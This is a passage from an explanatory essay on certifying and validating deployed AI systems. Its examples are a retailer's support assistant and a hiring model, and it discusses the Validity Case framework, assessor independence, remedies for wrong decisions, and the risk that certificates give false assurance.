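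Summaries solve part of the access problem because they let the retailer and the developer compare their data without exchanging customer messages or validation prompts. The developer's table of categories was enough for the forecast of 84.8%. For a finer comparison, the retailer could send the developer its averages on about 20 features, such as the share of messages in Polish and the average length. The developer would weight its own prompts so that their averages match the retailer's, apply those weights to its verdicts, and return the forecast, along with the largest weight and the effective sample size.

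This only corrects for features that someone thought to list, and it misses combinations of features unless the retailer sends those too. Small numbers can also identify people, for example if the retailer has only one customer who writes in Estonian. The retailer also has to trust the developer's arithmetic, though the developer could reduce that problem by giving an auditor a sealed copy of its verdicts before receiving the averages.

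A third party with both sets of messages could train a classifier on the pooled text to estimate weights and look for differences that nobody had listed. It could also check whether the two companies sort messages in the same way, which neither can easily do alone. If the developer files "my router keeps dropping the connection, this is ridiculous" under technical and the retailer files it under complaints, the table of categories is misleading even if every figure in it is accurate.

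But even full access to both companies' files would not help an auditor tell retailers A and B apart. The auditor would need assessments of the retailer's answers, or the authority to commission them.

It also matters who pays the assessor, because a deployer that wants a certificate has a reason to hire a lenient assessor. Mukundan and colleagues think independent assessment is warranted when the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested, or institutional incentives threaten credible review. Having both companies sign their own parts and publish the fields may be enough for a refund assistant, but it probably isn't for a tool that rejects job applicants.

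### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a broader document, the Validity Case, for public and private services that materially affect people's rights or opportunities. They base it partly on a 2017 judgment of India's Supreme Court that recognised privacy as a fundamental right. They argue that when an institution uses a claim about someone to justify how it treats them, it should have to show that the evidence supports the claim.

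A Validity Case covers seven questions. One, why the evidence applies to these people in this setting, concerns the match between deployment and validation conditions. The others are what the institution is claiming, whether its data measure that, what could undermine the inference, how much reliance the evidence justifies, who has to answer a challenge, and when reliance must change.

Their hiring example shows how much a certificate of matching inputs would leave out. An employer wants to reject applicants automatically, using a model that predicts who will stay for a year. The model predicted well among past employees, but the employer had chosen to hire those people, so the result may not hold for all applicants. New data might fix this mismatch. Managers also read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Even a perfect match would not support that reading, since people also leave because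 of bad working conditions or better offers. It also would not show that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment.

An assessor can reach four findings, each with its own response, and the support assistant could plausibly produce all of them:

| Finding | Response | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "Replies to distressed customers are appropriate", with no agreed standard |
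| The evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use, or withhold reliance | Complaints and non-English messages |
| The evidence supports a bounded use | Permit only that use, with monitoring | English technical questions |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a material assumption fails | Suspend reliance and reconsider past decisions | Billing |

The certificate has no field for reconsidering past decisions, and it should have one. If the assistant was already live when staff found the billing errors, some customers had been told they could return goods after three weeks and were then refused. Withdrawing the certificate protects later customers but doesn't help those already refused. Mukundan and colleagues list possible remedies: fresh assessment, corrected records and notices to anyone who received the wrong information. A certificate could name the person responsible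 for these remedies, along with the person who can suspend the system.

### False assurance and the case for explicit assumptions

A certificate can make people less careful. A customer or manager may see only the word "certified" and not the row that limits it to English technical questions. The deployer might fill in the form once and consider the matter settled. Mukundan and colleagues share this worry about their own proposal, writing that a completed template alone "provides no assurance" and that they don't want validation to become a one-time certificate for every later use. They also note that a restriction that appears only in technical documentation may have little effect on what staff do.

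The usual reply is Pearl and Bareinboim's argument for causal diagrams, that explicit assumptions can be challenged. A critic has nothing to dispute in "92% accurate", but an employee who handles marketplace orders can respond to "Only the mix of categories differs from validation" by pointing out that those customers have different refund rules. On this view, the form is worth having even when its assumptions turn out to be wrong, because someone is more likely to find out.

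That reply is partly right, but it depends on who can see the form and what they can do about it. An applicant rejected by a hiring model can't check whether the validation data represented people like her, because she has neither the data nor the model. Mukundan and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the institution, and argue that whoever reviews her complaint needs access to the evidence and the power to overrule the model. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Mukundan and colleagues call for studies of whether assessors reach consistent findings and whether people get effective remedies, and they don't count producing more documents as evidence of either.

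Some design choices would make false assurance less likely. The retailer could publish the refused certificate beside the granted one, so that anyone who reads about the 91.7% also sees the 79.1%. It could enforce the exclusions in software by sending billing questions to staff until that category passes, instead of relying on everyone to remember the written exclusion. The router could also stop sending technical questions to the assistant on 1 March 2027 unless someone has renewed the certificate, so that forgetting the expiry date would take up some staff time but wouldn't leave customers with an unchecked system.
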